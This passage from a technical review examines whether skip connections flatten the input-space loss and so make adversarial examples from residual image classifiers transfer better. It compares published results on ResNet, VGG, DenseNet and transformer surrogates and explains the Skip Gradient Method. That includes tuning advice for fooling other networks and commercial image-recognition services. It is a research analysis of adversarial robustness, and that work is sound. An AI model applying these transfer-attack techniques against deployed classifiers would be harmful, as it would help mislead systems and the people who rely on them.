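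The effect of a skip connection can be worked out exactly in a small case. In *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification*, Drabik, Lewis and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest weights that let a two-layer ReLU network with a single number as input classify all the training points with a fixed margin. Without a skip connection, an optimiser can get stuck at solutions that are not the best available. In one example with four training points, there are plateaus at objective values of 11 and 7, while the minimum is 6. If the network also has a skip connection from input to output, whose weights do not count towards the total, every point that satisfies the standard conditions for an optimum is a true optimum.

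Yet the best classifiers are the same functions of the input with or without the skip connection. So a skip connection can greatly improve the landscape in weight space without changing the best classifiers' loss around an input. It might still change the loss in practice by steering training away from inferior solutions, which have kinks where the best ones do not. The theorem also covers only one skip connection in a shallow network, which is very different from a stack of residual blocks.

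### A local guarantee from the last layer

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, used the connection between weight changes and image changes to derive a bound for deep networks. They split a network into its last weight matrix w and the feature extractor φ, which is everything before w, so the scores are wφ(x).

Suppose φ never stretches a distance by more than a factor K, and the feature vector φ(x) has a length of at least r. An L2 perturbation of length ε moves the features by at most Kε. The new feature vector can therefore be written as φ(x) + ΔAφ(x), where A is an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) and Δ is at most Kε/r. Multiplying by w gives

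w(φ(x) + ΔAφ(x)) = (w + ΔwA)φ(x)

The attack on the image thus has the same effect as a change of the last layer's weights by ΔwA. Next, Walter and colleagues expand the loss in this change. The first-order term vanishes if w minimises the loss on that image, which is only approximately true of a confident network. The second-order term is at most ½Δ²κ, where κ is the squared length of w times the trace of the loss's Hessian with respect to w. A bound on the third derivative takes care of the rest:

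rise in loss ≤ K²ε²κ/(2r²) + nK⁶ε³/(24r³)

where n is the number of entries in w.

A flat loss in the last layer means a small κ, which limits how fast the loss can rise near the image. But the last term remains even when κ is zero. For any tolerated rise in loss, the guaranteed radius stops growing at a ceiling proportional to r/K², so doubling K divides that ceiling by four.

K describes how φ responds to the image, which flatness in w does not measure. In a residual network, φ contains all the residual blocks, so they affect the loss in input space through K. The standard bound on K gives little reason to expect that skip connections flatten the loss there. If the residual branch f stretches distances by at most a factor Lip(f), then the block z + f(z) stretches them by at most 1 + Lip(f), as the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) sets out. For a given branch, adding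 the skip connection therefore raises the upper limit by 1. The actual stretch can be smaller. For example, a branch that computes −z/2 gives a block that halves every distance. Training may also produce different branches when a skip connection is present.

There is a further difficulty with κ. For the cross-entropy loss, it equals

κ = ‖w‖² · ‖φ(x)‖² · Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

where pⱼ is the predicted probability of class j. The sum vanishes for a fully confident network, and Walter and colleagues used this in an experiment on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. They multiplied w by factors between 0.25 and 50, which changes κ but not the predicted labels. Larger factors kept the loss flat over a longer stretch of a weak attack, up to a point where it suddenly shot up. As with the rescaled linear classifier, the flatter networks were just as easy to fool. The other architectures they tested gave consistent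 results, including VGG-11, which has no skip connections.

Along a stronger PGD attack, κ rose to a peak near the decision boundary, then fell almost to zero while the loss stayed high; by then the network was confidently wrong. The guarantee is therefore local, since flatness at a clean image does not ensure anything about what lies beyond the nearby boundary.

### Input gradients before training

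The weight-space plots can't settle the question, so studies of the input gradient are better evidence. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) asked how similar a network's gradients are at different inputs. They began with untrained networks that map one number to another, with 200 ReLUs per layer, and computed the slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. In a network with one hidden layer, the slope changed gradually from one input to the next. In a plain 24-layer network, it looked like white noise, so the slope at one input was almost useless for predicting the slope at the next. A 50-layer residual network fell in between.

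Their theory explains the difference by counting active ReLUs. Two inputs might each activate half of the ReLUs in every layer, with a quarter active for both. The usual random initialisation doubles the variance of the weights to make up for the inactive ReLUs, so each plain layer multiplies the variance of the gradient by 2 × ½ = 1. It multiplies the covariance between the gradients at the two inputs by 2 × ¼ = ½, so their correlation halves with every layer.

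A residual connection passes the gradient on unchanged, which adds 1 to both factors. Each block then multiplies the variance by 2 and the covariance by 1½, so the correlation falls by only a quarter per block. This is slower, but still exponential. The large improvement comes from combining residual connections with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values to a standard spread over a batch of images. The signal on the skip path grows from block to block, and normalisation divides the input of each branch by that growing spread. Later branches therefore contribute less and less to the gradient. The table gives the results for a depth of L, where β is a constant that multiplies each residual branch:

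| Untrained network | Variance of gradient | Correlation between inputs | Correlation at L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | (1/2)ᴸ | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| Residual, no batch normalisation | 2ᴸ | (3/4)ᴸ | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Residual, with batch normalisation | β²(L − 1) + 1 | falls roughly as 1/(β√L) | 0.1 for β = 1, 0.7 for β = 0.1 |

In plain networks, batch normalisation has the opposite effect and makes the gradients less alike. Without it, many ReLUs in deep layers are either on for every input or off for every input, which makes the network behave more like a linear one. Batch normalisation makes most of them switch on for about half the inputs.

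Balduzzi and colleagues found the same ordering in untrained convolutional networks of 2 to 50 layers, all with batch normalisation, on CIFAR-10 images. As depth increased, the gradients at different images lost their common structure much faster in the plain networks than in the residual ones.

This is the best support for the first link in input space, but the theory and the CIFAR-10 test compare gradients at separate images, whereas an attack moves a short distance from one image. Two inputs that close together share most of their active ReLUs, so their gradients can be similar even when those of separate images are unrelated. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved that if the depth is fixed and the layers are wide enough, the gradient of a plain random ReLU network hardly changes within a ball around an input.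 The ball is large enough to contain adversarial examples, and the network is almost linear within it even without skip connections. The proof requires widths far beyond those of any real network, so it doesn't show that the plain networks people normally use have steady gradients at the scale of an attack.

The analysis by Balduzzi and colleagues is also limited to random weights, and they expected the gradients to become more orderly as a network learns. They trained networks of about 200 layers without skip connections by pairing ReLUs so that each network started out exactly linear, and the results were comparable to a residual network's. A steady gradient at the start of training therefore seems to account for much of what residual connections contribute to trainability. These results don't show whether residual networks still have steadier gradients at the end of training, when an attacker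 uses them.

### Steadier but not smaller

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) proves that in an untrained ReLU network, fully connected or convolutional, the size of the input gradient depends on the number of input values, d, and hardly at all on how the layers are arranged. This seems to conflict with the result on shattered gradients. The sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries grows in proportion to √d, and so does the rise in loss that a small L∞ attack can cause. This happens because the usual initialisation gives smaller weights to units with more inputs, which exactly offsets the larger number of paths through the network. In the paper's experiments on enlarged CIFAR-10 images, the growth with √d persisted after training.

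This theorem is consistent with the correlation results because it concerns the size of the gradient, while the correlations measure how its direction varies from one input to another. In the first row of the table, the variance of a plain network's gradient stays the same at any depth, but the correlation between its gradients at different inputs collapses as depth increases.

The theorem does not cover residual networks, because it assumes that every connection has a random weight with an average of zero, and a residual connection has a fixed weight of 1. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues write that the principles extend to residual networks, but the calculation by Balduzzi and colleagues shows that gradients are larger there. With batch normalisation, β = 1 and 100 layers, the gradient's variance is 100, so a typical gradient is ten times as large as in the plain network. With β = 0.1, it is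 1.4 times as large. In a network without batch normalisation, dividing the output of each block by √2 brings the variance back to 1 and leaves the correlation at (3/4)ᴸ, so the gradients are the same size as in a plain network but steadier.

Before training, residual connections make the gradient steadier and, if anything, larger. Taken literally, the claim that they flatten the natural loss in input space is therefore wrong for these networks. It holds only if "flatten" means making the gradient steadier.

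### What measurements on trained networks show

To test that version after training, one needs a measure of curvature that ignores the size of the gradient. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) proposes the normalised curvature

C(x) = ‖H‖ / (‖∇ℓ(x)‖ + c)

where H is the Hessian with respect to the image and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Like the Hessian itself, C misses the kinks of the ReLUs.

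*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) measured C at 3,200 ImageNet images. Adversarial training and training with a penalty on the size of the gradient each lowered C by more than three orders of magnitude. These comparisons are between training methods, so they don't measure the effect of skip connections, but they suggest that an effect of architecture would be easy to miss unless the networks were trained the same way.

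Comparisons between ordinary VGG and residual networks, such as Jiang and Chen's measurements of gradient consistency, show no sign of a large smoothing effect. *Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds* (2023) measured the curvature of the surface that images form inside a network. In twelve trained networks, six VGG and six residual, this curvature followed a similar step-like pattern from layer to layer. It describes the internal representation rather than the loss, so it bears on the first link only indirectly.

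Bolshim and Kugaevskikh (2026), in *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures*, came closer to the comparison needed for the first link. They trained fully connected networks of 8, 10 and 12 layers on CIFAR-10, with and without skip connections, and measured how much each layer can amplify a small change in its input. After training, the largest amplification by any layer was between 2.5 and 2.8 in the plain networks and about 1.3 in the residual ones. The average growth rate across the whole network differed much less, at 0.04 to 0.08 for the plain networks and 0.03 to 0.04 for the residual ones.

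Bolshim and Kugaevskikh also measured the parts of the Hessian that link the activations of one layer to those of another. These shrank roughly exponentially with the distance between layers in the plain networks, and much more slowly in the residual networks. This result describes how curvature spreads between layers, so it does not show that the loss curves less around an input image. They warn that the comparison does not isolate the effect of skip connections, because the plain networks had a normalisation step that the residual ones lacked.

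Measuring input gradients in trained networks that differ only in their skip connections would be a clean test of the first link. No such test was found for the convolutional networks usually used as surrogates, although one may exist. Without one, the claim that residual connections smooth the natural loss of a trained surrogate is extrapolated from untrained networks.

Transformer blocks also contain residual connections, but transformers need separate evidence. Walter and colleagues point out that attention, the operation that lets different parts of the input influence one another, can add to the curvature that comes from the final step, which turns scores into probabilities. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh trace possible sources of this extra curvature to the products and the softmax function inside attention, but their experiment on attention used only a minimal model and synthetic data.

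## Do adversarial examples from residual networks transfer better?

If residual connections flatten the natural loss, and a flat natural loss helps transfer, then adversarial examples made on residual networks should fool unseen targets more often than those made on comparable networks without residual connections. Several papers report success rates for different surrogates under ordinary attacks such as FGSM and PGD, which use the surrogate's unmodified gradient. On ImageNet, examples made on residual surrogates usually transfer better than those made on VGG surrogates, but it is much less clear that the residual connections are the reason.

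### ResNet, DenseNet and VGG surrogates

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, tried six ImageNet networks against each other, two each from the ResNet, VGG and DenseNet families. They used 5,000 images that all the networks classified correctly, and an iterative attack with a budget of 15/255 and five steps. Their VGG networks contained batch normalisation. The success rates for three of the targets, in per cent, were:

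| Surrogate | Target ResNet-101 | Target VGG16 | Target DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 43.4 | 51.7 | 49.2 |
| ResNet-101 | – | 40.0 | 46.9 |
| VGG13 | 10.8 | 90.7 | 15.9 |
| VGG16 | 11.1 | – | 16.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 50.7 | 57.8 | – |
| DenseNet-161 | 54.6 | 55.9 | 78.5 |

Adversarial examples from the surrogates with skip connections succeeded against ResNet-101 and DenseNet-121 roughly three to five times as often as those from the VGGs. The flat-loss explanation predicts this advantage.

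However, similarity between surrogate and target could produce the same pattern. VGG13's adversarial examples fooled VGG16 on 90.7% of the images, so they can transfer very well. Every target outside the VGG family had skip connections, as did the ResNet and DenseNet surrogates but not the VGG surrogates. The high success rates of ResNets and DenseNets against VGG16 don't rule out this explanation, because VGG16 may be easy to fool. A fairer comparison needs a target unrelated to any of the surrogates.

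The effect of repeating the gradient step also differed between surrogates. FGSM from VGG16 fooled ResNet-101 on 15.6% of the images, more than the iterative attack did. From the ResNets and DenseNets, the iterative attack did better than FGSM on every target. This would make sense if the VGGs had more model-specific curvature for a longer attack to exploit. But in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which used ten smaller steps, the iterative attack from ResNet-50 did worse than FGSM on all seven other normally trained networks, including VGG-16. Iteration therefore does not reliably improve transfer from residual surrogates.

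### The effect of batch normalisation

Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, provide a better comparison, because they tested VGG19 and ResNet-50 both with and without batch normalisation. One of their targets was Inception-V3, which belongs to neither family and has no residual connections. With an iterative version of FGSM, they found:

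| Surrogate | Clean accuracy | Success on Inception-V3 | Success on DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 with batch normalisation | 74.2% | 20.1% | 49.5% |
| VGG19 without | 72.4% | 32.1% | 65.7% |
| ResNet-50 with batch normalisation | 76.5% | 34.2% | 80.1% |
| ResNet-50 without | 71.6% | 72.1% | 94.3% |

The two networks without batch normalisation are almost equally accurate, yet adversarial examples from ResNet-50 fooled Inception-V3 more than twice as often as those from VGG19. This is the strongest evidence here that residual networks can be better surrogates, and similarity to the target does not obviously explain it. However, the networks also differ in depth and layer design, and their training may differ too, since Benz and colleagues took the VGGs from a public library and trained the ResNets themselves.

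Batch normalisation affected transfer more than the choice between ResNet-50 and VGG19 did. Removing it from ResNet-50 raised the success rate on Inception-V3 by 38 points, while the two architectures differed by 14 points when both had it. Adversarial examples from a VGG19 without batch normalisation and an ordinary ResNet-50 had almost the same success rate on this target (32.1% and 34.2%).

On CIFAR-10, Benz and colleagues compared VGG16 with ResNet-18, which has a similar depth, and the residual network's advantage disappeared. With batch normalisation, VGG16 was the better surrogate against four of five networks, including ResNet-50 (85.7% versus 80.7%). ResNet-18 was better only against a wide residual network (85.7% versus 83.3%). Without batch normalisation, the two were within about two points of each other on all five targets, although most rates were close to 100%.

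This is evidence against a general benefit from residual connections, since four of the five targets had skip connections and so adversarial examples from ResNet-18 should have transferred better to them. The flat-loss explanation may still hold if these networks are too shallow to show the effect. In Li and colleagues' weight-space plots, skip connections also made little visible difference at 20 layers.

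### The study that favoured VGG

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, came to the opposite conclusion from Wu, Zhu and colleagues. They compared 18 ImageNet networks in 306 surrogate–target pairs. For every attack they tried, adversarial examples from VGG16 and VGG19 transferred significantly better than those from any other network. They suggest that the other networks developed from VGG's simple convolutional design.

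The type of attack doesn't explain the disagreement. Both groups used FGSM and an iterative version of it, and in the experiments of Wu, Zhu and colleagues, adversarial examples from VGGs transferred less well than those from ResNets with both attacks. Against DenseNet-121, for example, FGSM had a success rate of 21.1% with examples from VGG16 and 33.2% with examples from ResNet-101.

Batch normalisation probably explains part of it. Su and colleagues don't state whether their VGGs had it, but their VGG16's accuracy of 71.5% is close to the 71.6% that Benz and colleagues give for the version without batch normalisation, and below the 73.4% for the version with it. If their VGGs did lack it, Su and colleagues tested the more transferable kind. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in Benz and colleagues' comparison, adversarial examples from even the VGG19 without batch normalisation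 transferred less well than those from an ordinary ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 and ResNet-152, and better only to MobileNet-V2 (77.6% against 73.4%).

For the iterative attack, Su and colleagues also set a limit of 0.1 to 0.3 on changes to pixels scaled from 0 to 1 (about 26 to 77 of the 255 brightness steps), which is 1.7 to 5 times the limit used by Wu, Zhu and colleagues. Large perturbations may favour different surrogates from small ones, but neither paper tests this at a common limit.

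Another difference is that Su and colleagues added a white border when the target expected larger images than the surrogate. An adversarial example made on a VGG network, which normally takes images 224 pixels wide, would then reach a 299-pixel Inception network with a border that might itself cause some errors. We can't tell how much each of these conditions contributes without an experiment that changes one at a time.

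### More skip connections, or more depth?

Another way to test the prediction is to compare residual networks of different sizes. In *Skip Connections Matter*, Wu and colleagues attacked Inception-V3 with ten steps of PGD at a budget of 16/255. They used eight surrogates and 5,000 images that all eight classified correctly. I list the number of residual blocks for the ResNets, each of which has one residual connection:

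| Surrogate | Residual blocks | Success on Inception-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 8 | 23.2% |
| ResNet-34 | 16 | 24.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 16 | 22.8% |
| ResNet-101 | 33 | 23.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 50 | 26.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | – | 30.7% |
| DenseNet-169 | – | 30.9% |
| DenseNet-201 | – | 36.0% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that more skip connections make adversarial examples more transferable, especially with SGM, their modified attack. Under plain PGD, the ResNets provide only weak evidence for this. Going from 8 to 50 residual connections added 3.3 points, and doubling their number between ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 changed almost nothing. The DenseNets did better, but they differ from ResNets in more than the number of skip connections, since they concatenate the outputs of earlier layers instead of adding them.

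Wu, Zhu and colleagues found that adversarial examples from deeper surrogates often transfer less well. Examples from ResNet-18 fooled VGG13 on 58.0% of the images, and examples from ResNet-101 on only 41.6%. But the effect depends on the target. The difference was small on DenseNet-121 (49.2% for ResNet-18 and 46.9% for ResNet-101), and on DenseNet-161 ResNet-101 did better (43.2% against 35.8%). Their CIFAR-10 results also mostly favoured shallower residual networks.

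*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) tested ResNet surrogates against commercial image-recognition services from Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu, and found that surrogate depth had little effect on transfer. In a regression that accounted for the service, the attack and the training method, adversarial examples from surrogates with 34 or 50 layers had a misclassification rate 0.2 points above that of examples from ResNet-18, a difference indistinguishable from zero. In a second task, guessing gender from a face, examples from ResNet-50 did about two points worse than those from ResNet-18.

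These comparisons can't isolate the effect of residual connections, because a deeper ResNet has more layers as well as more residual connections. Depth seems to hurt transfer even without residual connections. Wu, Zhu and colleagues trained plain fully connected networks on MNIST and attacked them with FGSM. Examples from a network with two hidden layers fooled a four-layer network 48.3% of the time, compared with 29.0% for examples from an eight-layer network. Residual connections might therefore offset some of the harm from depth, which would explain why success rates barely change across the ResNets. That pattern is evidence against a simple rule that more residual connections mean more transfer, but it doesn't show that residual connections have no effect.

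### Surrogates from other families

Residual connections are also common outside ResNets. Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them with attention, have two in every block. The 2024 paper on generalised skip connections by Wang and colleagues includes plain PGD results for a transformer (ViT-B), ResNet-50 and Inception-V3, again with ten steps and a budget of 16/255:

| Surrogate | Skip connections? | VGG16 | Inception-V4 | ConViT-B | TNT-S |
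|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | yes | 45.0% | 13.7% | 2.8% | 13.3% |
| Inception-V3 | no | 29.7% | 29.6% | 2.1% | 10.0% |
| ViT-B | yes | 16.3% | 7.6% | 17.1% | 26.0% |

ResNet-50's adversarial examples transferred best to VGG16, which is not closely related to any of the three surrogates. ViT-B's transferred much less well than Inception-V3's, even though ViT-B has skip connections, so skip connections alone do not make a network a good surrogate. Even the 16.3% may include some ordinary mistakes by VGG16, because Wang and colleagues selected images that the surrogates classified correctly but did not require the targets to do so.

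The result depends strongly on how similar the surrogate is to the target, as the other columns show. Inception-V3 was the best surrogate against Inception-V4, and ViT-B was the best against ConViT-B and TNT-S, both transformers. Wang and colleagues also point to Visformer-S, a transformer with several convolutional parts. Adversarial examples from ViT-B fooled it only 7.3% of the time, slightly less often than those from ResNet-50.

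Adversarial examples from ResNet-50 did 15 points better against VGG16 than those from Inception-V3, but image size may account for some of the gap. Inception-V3 takes larger images than VGG16, so Wang and colleagues had to shrink its adversarial examples before testing them. Su and colleagues found that resizing can considerably weaken a transferred attack.

Other recent comparisons use attacks designed to improve transfer, so they are weaker evidence about ordinary gradients. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation* (2025) describes ViT-B as inherently difficult to transfer from. But in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), ViT-B and another transformer, Swin-T, were better surrogates than convolutional networks when the targets were MLP-Mixer and ResMLP, which are built mainly from fully connected layers. Whether a transformer is a good surrogate thus depends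 on the target.

### Accuracy, training and chance

A surrogate's accuracy also affects transfer, but higher accuracy doesn't always help. On CIFAR-10, Wu, Zhu and colleagues found that adversarial examples from LeNet, a small early network with 76.9% accuracy, fooled ResNet-20 only 30.8% of the time, while those from a DenseNet with 94.2% accuracy fooled it 92.9% of the time. They argue that accurate networks have similar boundaries between classes. However, when Benz and colleagues removed batch normalisation from the networks they tested, the networks became less accurate but their adversarial examples transferred better.

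Adversarial examples from the same architecture can transfer differently depending on how long the surrogate was trained. Benz and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 at different points in its training and found, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, that transfer improved sharply during the early epochs and then gradually declined. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) also reports strong transfer from networks whose training stopped early. A difference in transfer between two downloaded networks may therefore be partly due to how long their developers trained them.

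Adversarial training can have an even larger effect on transfer. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) used four architectures as surrogates, all with skip connections. On average, the adversarially trained versions produced more transferable examples than the standard ones.

Some of the difference in transfer between two surrogates is due to chance. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) compared two surrogates with the same architecture, training data and attack settings but different random starting weights, and found noticeable differences in transfer. The error margins in *Skip Connections Matter* don't include this variation, because they come from repeating the attack on the same trained networks. The differences of one to three points between ResNets could easily be due to different starting weights.

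### What a controlled test would look like

To control for these confounders, a comparison of surrogates with and without residual connections would need to match the two versions in depth, width, normalisation, training data and accuracy. It would also need to train each version from several random starts and use targets from unrelated families.

Deep networks with and without skip connections are hard to match in accuracy. Removing the skip connections more than doubled the test error of Li and colleagues' 56-layer network. Their 20-layer networks were much closer in accuracy, but their weight-space plots were also much closer in shape. Stopping the residual network's training early could equalise the accuracy, but that would itself affect transfer.

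No published experiment found for this comparison runs the whole test. Benz and colleagues tested the part about smoothness by training ResNet-20 and ResNet-56, two designs for small images, with and without skip connections. They measured how steady the input gradient was, using a cosine measure much like Jiang and Chen's local gradient consistency. Removing the skip connections made almost no difference in ResNet-20. In ResNet-56 it made a large difference early in training, but only a marginal one by the end.

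This is more direct evidence on the first link than comparisons between different architectures, and it suggests that training largely removes the steadying effect seen in untrained networks. Benz and colleagues didn't report how well adversarial examples from these networks transferred, and the result may not hold for larger ImageNet networks. But Jiang and Chen's ImageNet measurements don't support the flat-loss explanation either. The gradient was steadier in VGG-16 than in ResNet-50, even though ResNet-50 is usually the better surrogate.

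## What does favouring the gradient through skip connections show?

A ResNet and a VGG network differ in more than their skip connections, which confounds comparisons between them. In *Skip Connections Matter*, Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the surrogate fixed and changing only how the attacker computes the gradient. Their attack, the Skip Gradient Method (SGM), gives more weight to the gradient that passes through skip connections. SGM makes adversarial examples from residual networks transfer much better, but this doesn't show that a flat loss is the reason.

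### Eight routes through three blocks

If each block handles a single number, the gradient that travels back through three residual blocks picks up the factor (1 + f₃′)(1 + f₂′)(1 + f₁′). SGM multiplies the derivative f′ of every residual branch by a factor γ between 0 and 1, and leaves the 1s alone. The product then becomes

(1 + γf₃′)(1 + γf₂′)(1 + γf₁′) = 1 + γ(f₁′ + f₂′ + f₃′) + γ²(f₂′f₁′ + f₃′f₁′ + f₃′f₂′) + γ³f₃′f₂′f₁′

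A route through k branches now carries the factor γᵏ. Setting γ = 1 gives the ordinary gradient. If every branch derivative equals 1, the eight routes contribute these shares of the total:

| Branches on the route | Number of routes | Share at γ = 1 | Share at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12.5% | 29.6% |
| 1 | 3 | 37.5% | 44.4% |
| 2 | 3 | 37.5% | 22.2% |
| 3 | 1 | 12.5% | 3.7% |

In a deep network, the route that skips every branch still contributes negligibly to the gradient, and lowering γ mainly favours shorter routes over longer ones. With 50 blocks, as in ResNet-152, and if every branch derivative is still 1, the average route passes through 25 branches at γ = 1, about 17 at γ = 0.5 and about 8 at γ = 0.2.

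The attack uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, so the reweighting matters only where it changes a sign. Suppose the skip connection contributes (2, 1) to the gradient at two pixels and the residual branch contributes (1, −1.5). The ordinary gradient is (3, −0.5), so the attacker brightens the first pixel and darkens the second. Setting γ = 0.5 halves the residual branch's contribution, which makes the gradient (2.5, 0.25), so the attacker brightens both.

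### How much SGM improves transfer

Wu and colleagues started with a small experiment on the last three blocks of a ResNet-18. They attacked 5,000 ImageNet images with an iterative version of FGSM at a budget of 16/255 and tested the results on VGG19. When they dropped the gradient through the last two residual branches entirely, the success rate rose from 52.52% to 62.10%. But if the whole gradient passes through skip connections, the success rate falls, because this leaves the attack with very little information about the image.

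SGM shrinks the branch gradients instead of removing them. With γ = 0.5 and ten steps of PGD, it raised the success rate on Inception-V3 from 26.6% to 44.8% for ResNet-152 and from 36.0% to 65.5% for DenseNet-201. The results for all eight surrogates were:

| Surrogate | Success with SGM | Gain over plain PGD, in points |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 28.9% | 5.7 |
| ResNet-34 | 43.4% | 19.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 36.7% | 13.9 |
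| ResNet-101 | 38.4% | 15.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 44.8% | 18.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 57.4% | 26.7 |
| DenseNet-169 | 60.5% | 29.6 |
| DenseNet-201 | 65.5% | 29.5 |

Among the ResNets that share a block design (50, 101 and 152 layers), the gain grew with the number of skip connections. But that number isn't the only factor, since ResNet-34, which has 16 skip connections, gained more than ResNet-152, which has 50.

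The best γ depends on the surrogate and hardly on the target, so an attacker can tune it against any other network they have access to. For ResNets, transfer improved as γ fell to about 0.2. At that setting, the success rate from ResNet-152 to Inception-V3 was 57.2%. For DenseNets, the best γ was around 0.5.

SGM also improves transfer further when combined with other methods. Two common ones are momentum, which averages the gradient over successive steps, and input diversity, which randomly transforms the image before each step. Together they gave a 76.7% success rate for attacks transferred from DenseNet-201 to Inception-V3, and adding SGM raised this to 85.7%.

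### A different direction on the same loss surface

SGM changes the direction in which the attacker moves across the surrogate's loss surface. It doesn't change the surrogate's weights or predictions, so the loss at every image stays the same. Its success therefore can't come from a flatter surface.

There is no "SGM loss" whose flatness one could measure. For a single block, the SGM gradient equals γ times the true gradient plus (1 − γ) times the gradient arriving at the block's output. When the input has more than one dimension, this sum is generally not the gradient of any function.

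SGM could still bear on the more promising reading of "flat", which is a steady gradient direction. The calculation by Balduzzi and colleagues for untrained networks suggests that it should make the direction steadier. In a residual network without batch normalisation, each block multiplies the correlation between the gradients at two separate images by 3/4. If the backward pass shrinks each branch's contribution by γ, the same reasoning gives a factor of

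(1 + γ²/2) / (1 + γ²)

The correlation over one block is 0.9 for γ = 0.5 and 0.98 for γ = 0.2. Over 16 blocks, it would be 0.01 for the ordinary gradient, 0.19 for γ = 0.5 and 0.73 for γ = 0.2. These figures are for random weights and separate images, so they are at most a reason to look for the same effect in trained networks.

Some of Wu and colleagues' results for trained networks fit this idea. They attacked each surrogate directly with a single step. No direction can beat the true gradient for a tiny budget, and SGM did not help below 2/255. At larger budgets the SGM step fooled the surrogate more often than FGSM did, with the largest improvements between 4/255 and 16/255. So over that distance the true gradient at the clean image is a worse guide than the reweighted one. Wu and colleagues suggest that the loss landscape changes over the course of the step and that the gradient through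 the skip connections is more reliable when it does.

Their other comment on the landscape goes against the flat-loss explanation. One-step attacks on the surrogate became less successful as it grew from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152 and from DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-201. They think this is probably because more complex networks have a steeper loss. If so, the networks with the most skip connections would have the least flat loss. But a steep loss can have a constant gradient, so curvature more likely explains why a single step fails.

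The gain from SGM also depends on the number of attack steps. From ResNet-152 to Inception-V3, with γ = 0.5, SGM added 3.8 points to a one-step attack (25.7% to 29.4%) and 18.3 points to a ten-step attack. If SGM mainly found a better direction at the clean image, the one-step attack would probably have gained more. Most of the benefit seems to arise later, when an ordinary iterative attack starts to overfit the surrogate.

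The size of the finished perturbations roughly indicates how steadily the pixels moved in one direction. Wu and colleagues report a root-mean-square change per pixel of 6.29 brightness levels for PGD, 7.71 for SGM and 12.55 for the momentum attack. Each of the ten steps moves a pixel by 2 levels. Starting from the clean image, a pixel that always moves the same way reaches the limit of 16, while random signs at every step would give a root-mean-square change of 2√10 ≈ 6.3, almost exactly PGD's figure. This doesn't prove that PGD's signs were random, because some pixels may have moved steadily while others went back and forth. But SGM's steps must have reinforced each other somewhat more than PGD's.

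Larger perturbations tend to transfer better, so their size may explain part of SGM's advantage, but it can't explain all of it. The momentum attack produced much larger perturbations than SGM, yet with ResNet-152 as the source model it succeeded less often against both VGG19 (65.4% versus 79.9%) and Inception-V3 (50.2% versus 57.2%). Momentum also steadies an attack's steps, so steadier steps aren't enough to explain SGM's results either. The direction of SGM's steps must work better against other networks.

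### From low-level features to the data distribution

Wu and colleagues attribute SGM's success to low-level features, the simple patterns that a network detects in its early layers. Skip connections carry these features forward, and different networks are likely to share them. Features from later layers are more specific to one network. On this account, SGM directs the attack at the shared features, and it fails at very small γ because the attack then ignores the features that identify the class. The explanation is plausible, but the 2020 experiments measured success rates, not which features the perturbations alter.

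In the longer 2024 version, Wang and colleagues used SmoothGrad, which highlights the pixels that most affect a network's output, on four images and a DenseNet-121. As γ fell from 1 to 0.5, the highlighted areas spread from small patches to larger parts of the image, and the adversarial examples became more effective against ResNet-50. ResNet-50's confidence in the correct label fell from 41% to almost zero for one image and from 20% to 5.5% for another. Wang and colleagues conclude that SGM shifts perturbations from local to global features. Four images are little evidence, however, and "global" is not the same as "low-level", since an edge is a low-level feature but very local.

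Their theoretical explanation uses the distribution of natural images. The idea comes from Zhu, Sun and Li (2022), in *Rethinking Adversarial Transferability from a Data Distribution Perspective*. They noticed that some images fool several networks with a little random noise added, and that adversarial examples made from these images transfer unusually well. They hypothesise that such images lie where training data are sparse, so no network has learned to classify them reliably. An attack should then transfer better if it moves an image towards such a region. *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this approach with earlier explanations based on the model, such as its architecture, capacity or decision boundary.

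The corresponding measure is the alignment between the adversarial attack and the "intrinsic attack", or AAI. Let p(x|y) be the probability density of natural images with label y. The gradient of log p(x|y) points towards more typical images of that class, so the intrinsic attack goes the opposite way. AAI is the average over natural images

AAI = −E[ (∇ℓ/‖∇ℓ‖) · ∇log p(x|y) ]

and a higher value means that the attack heads more directly towards untypical images. (Wang and colleagues print the definition without the minus sign, but their interpretation and their proof both need it.)

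Nobody knows p exactly, but integration by parts removes it from the expression if the density fades to zero at the edges:

AAI = E[ div(∇ℓ/‖∇ℓ‖) ]

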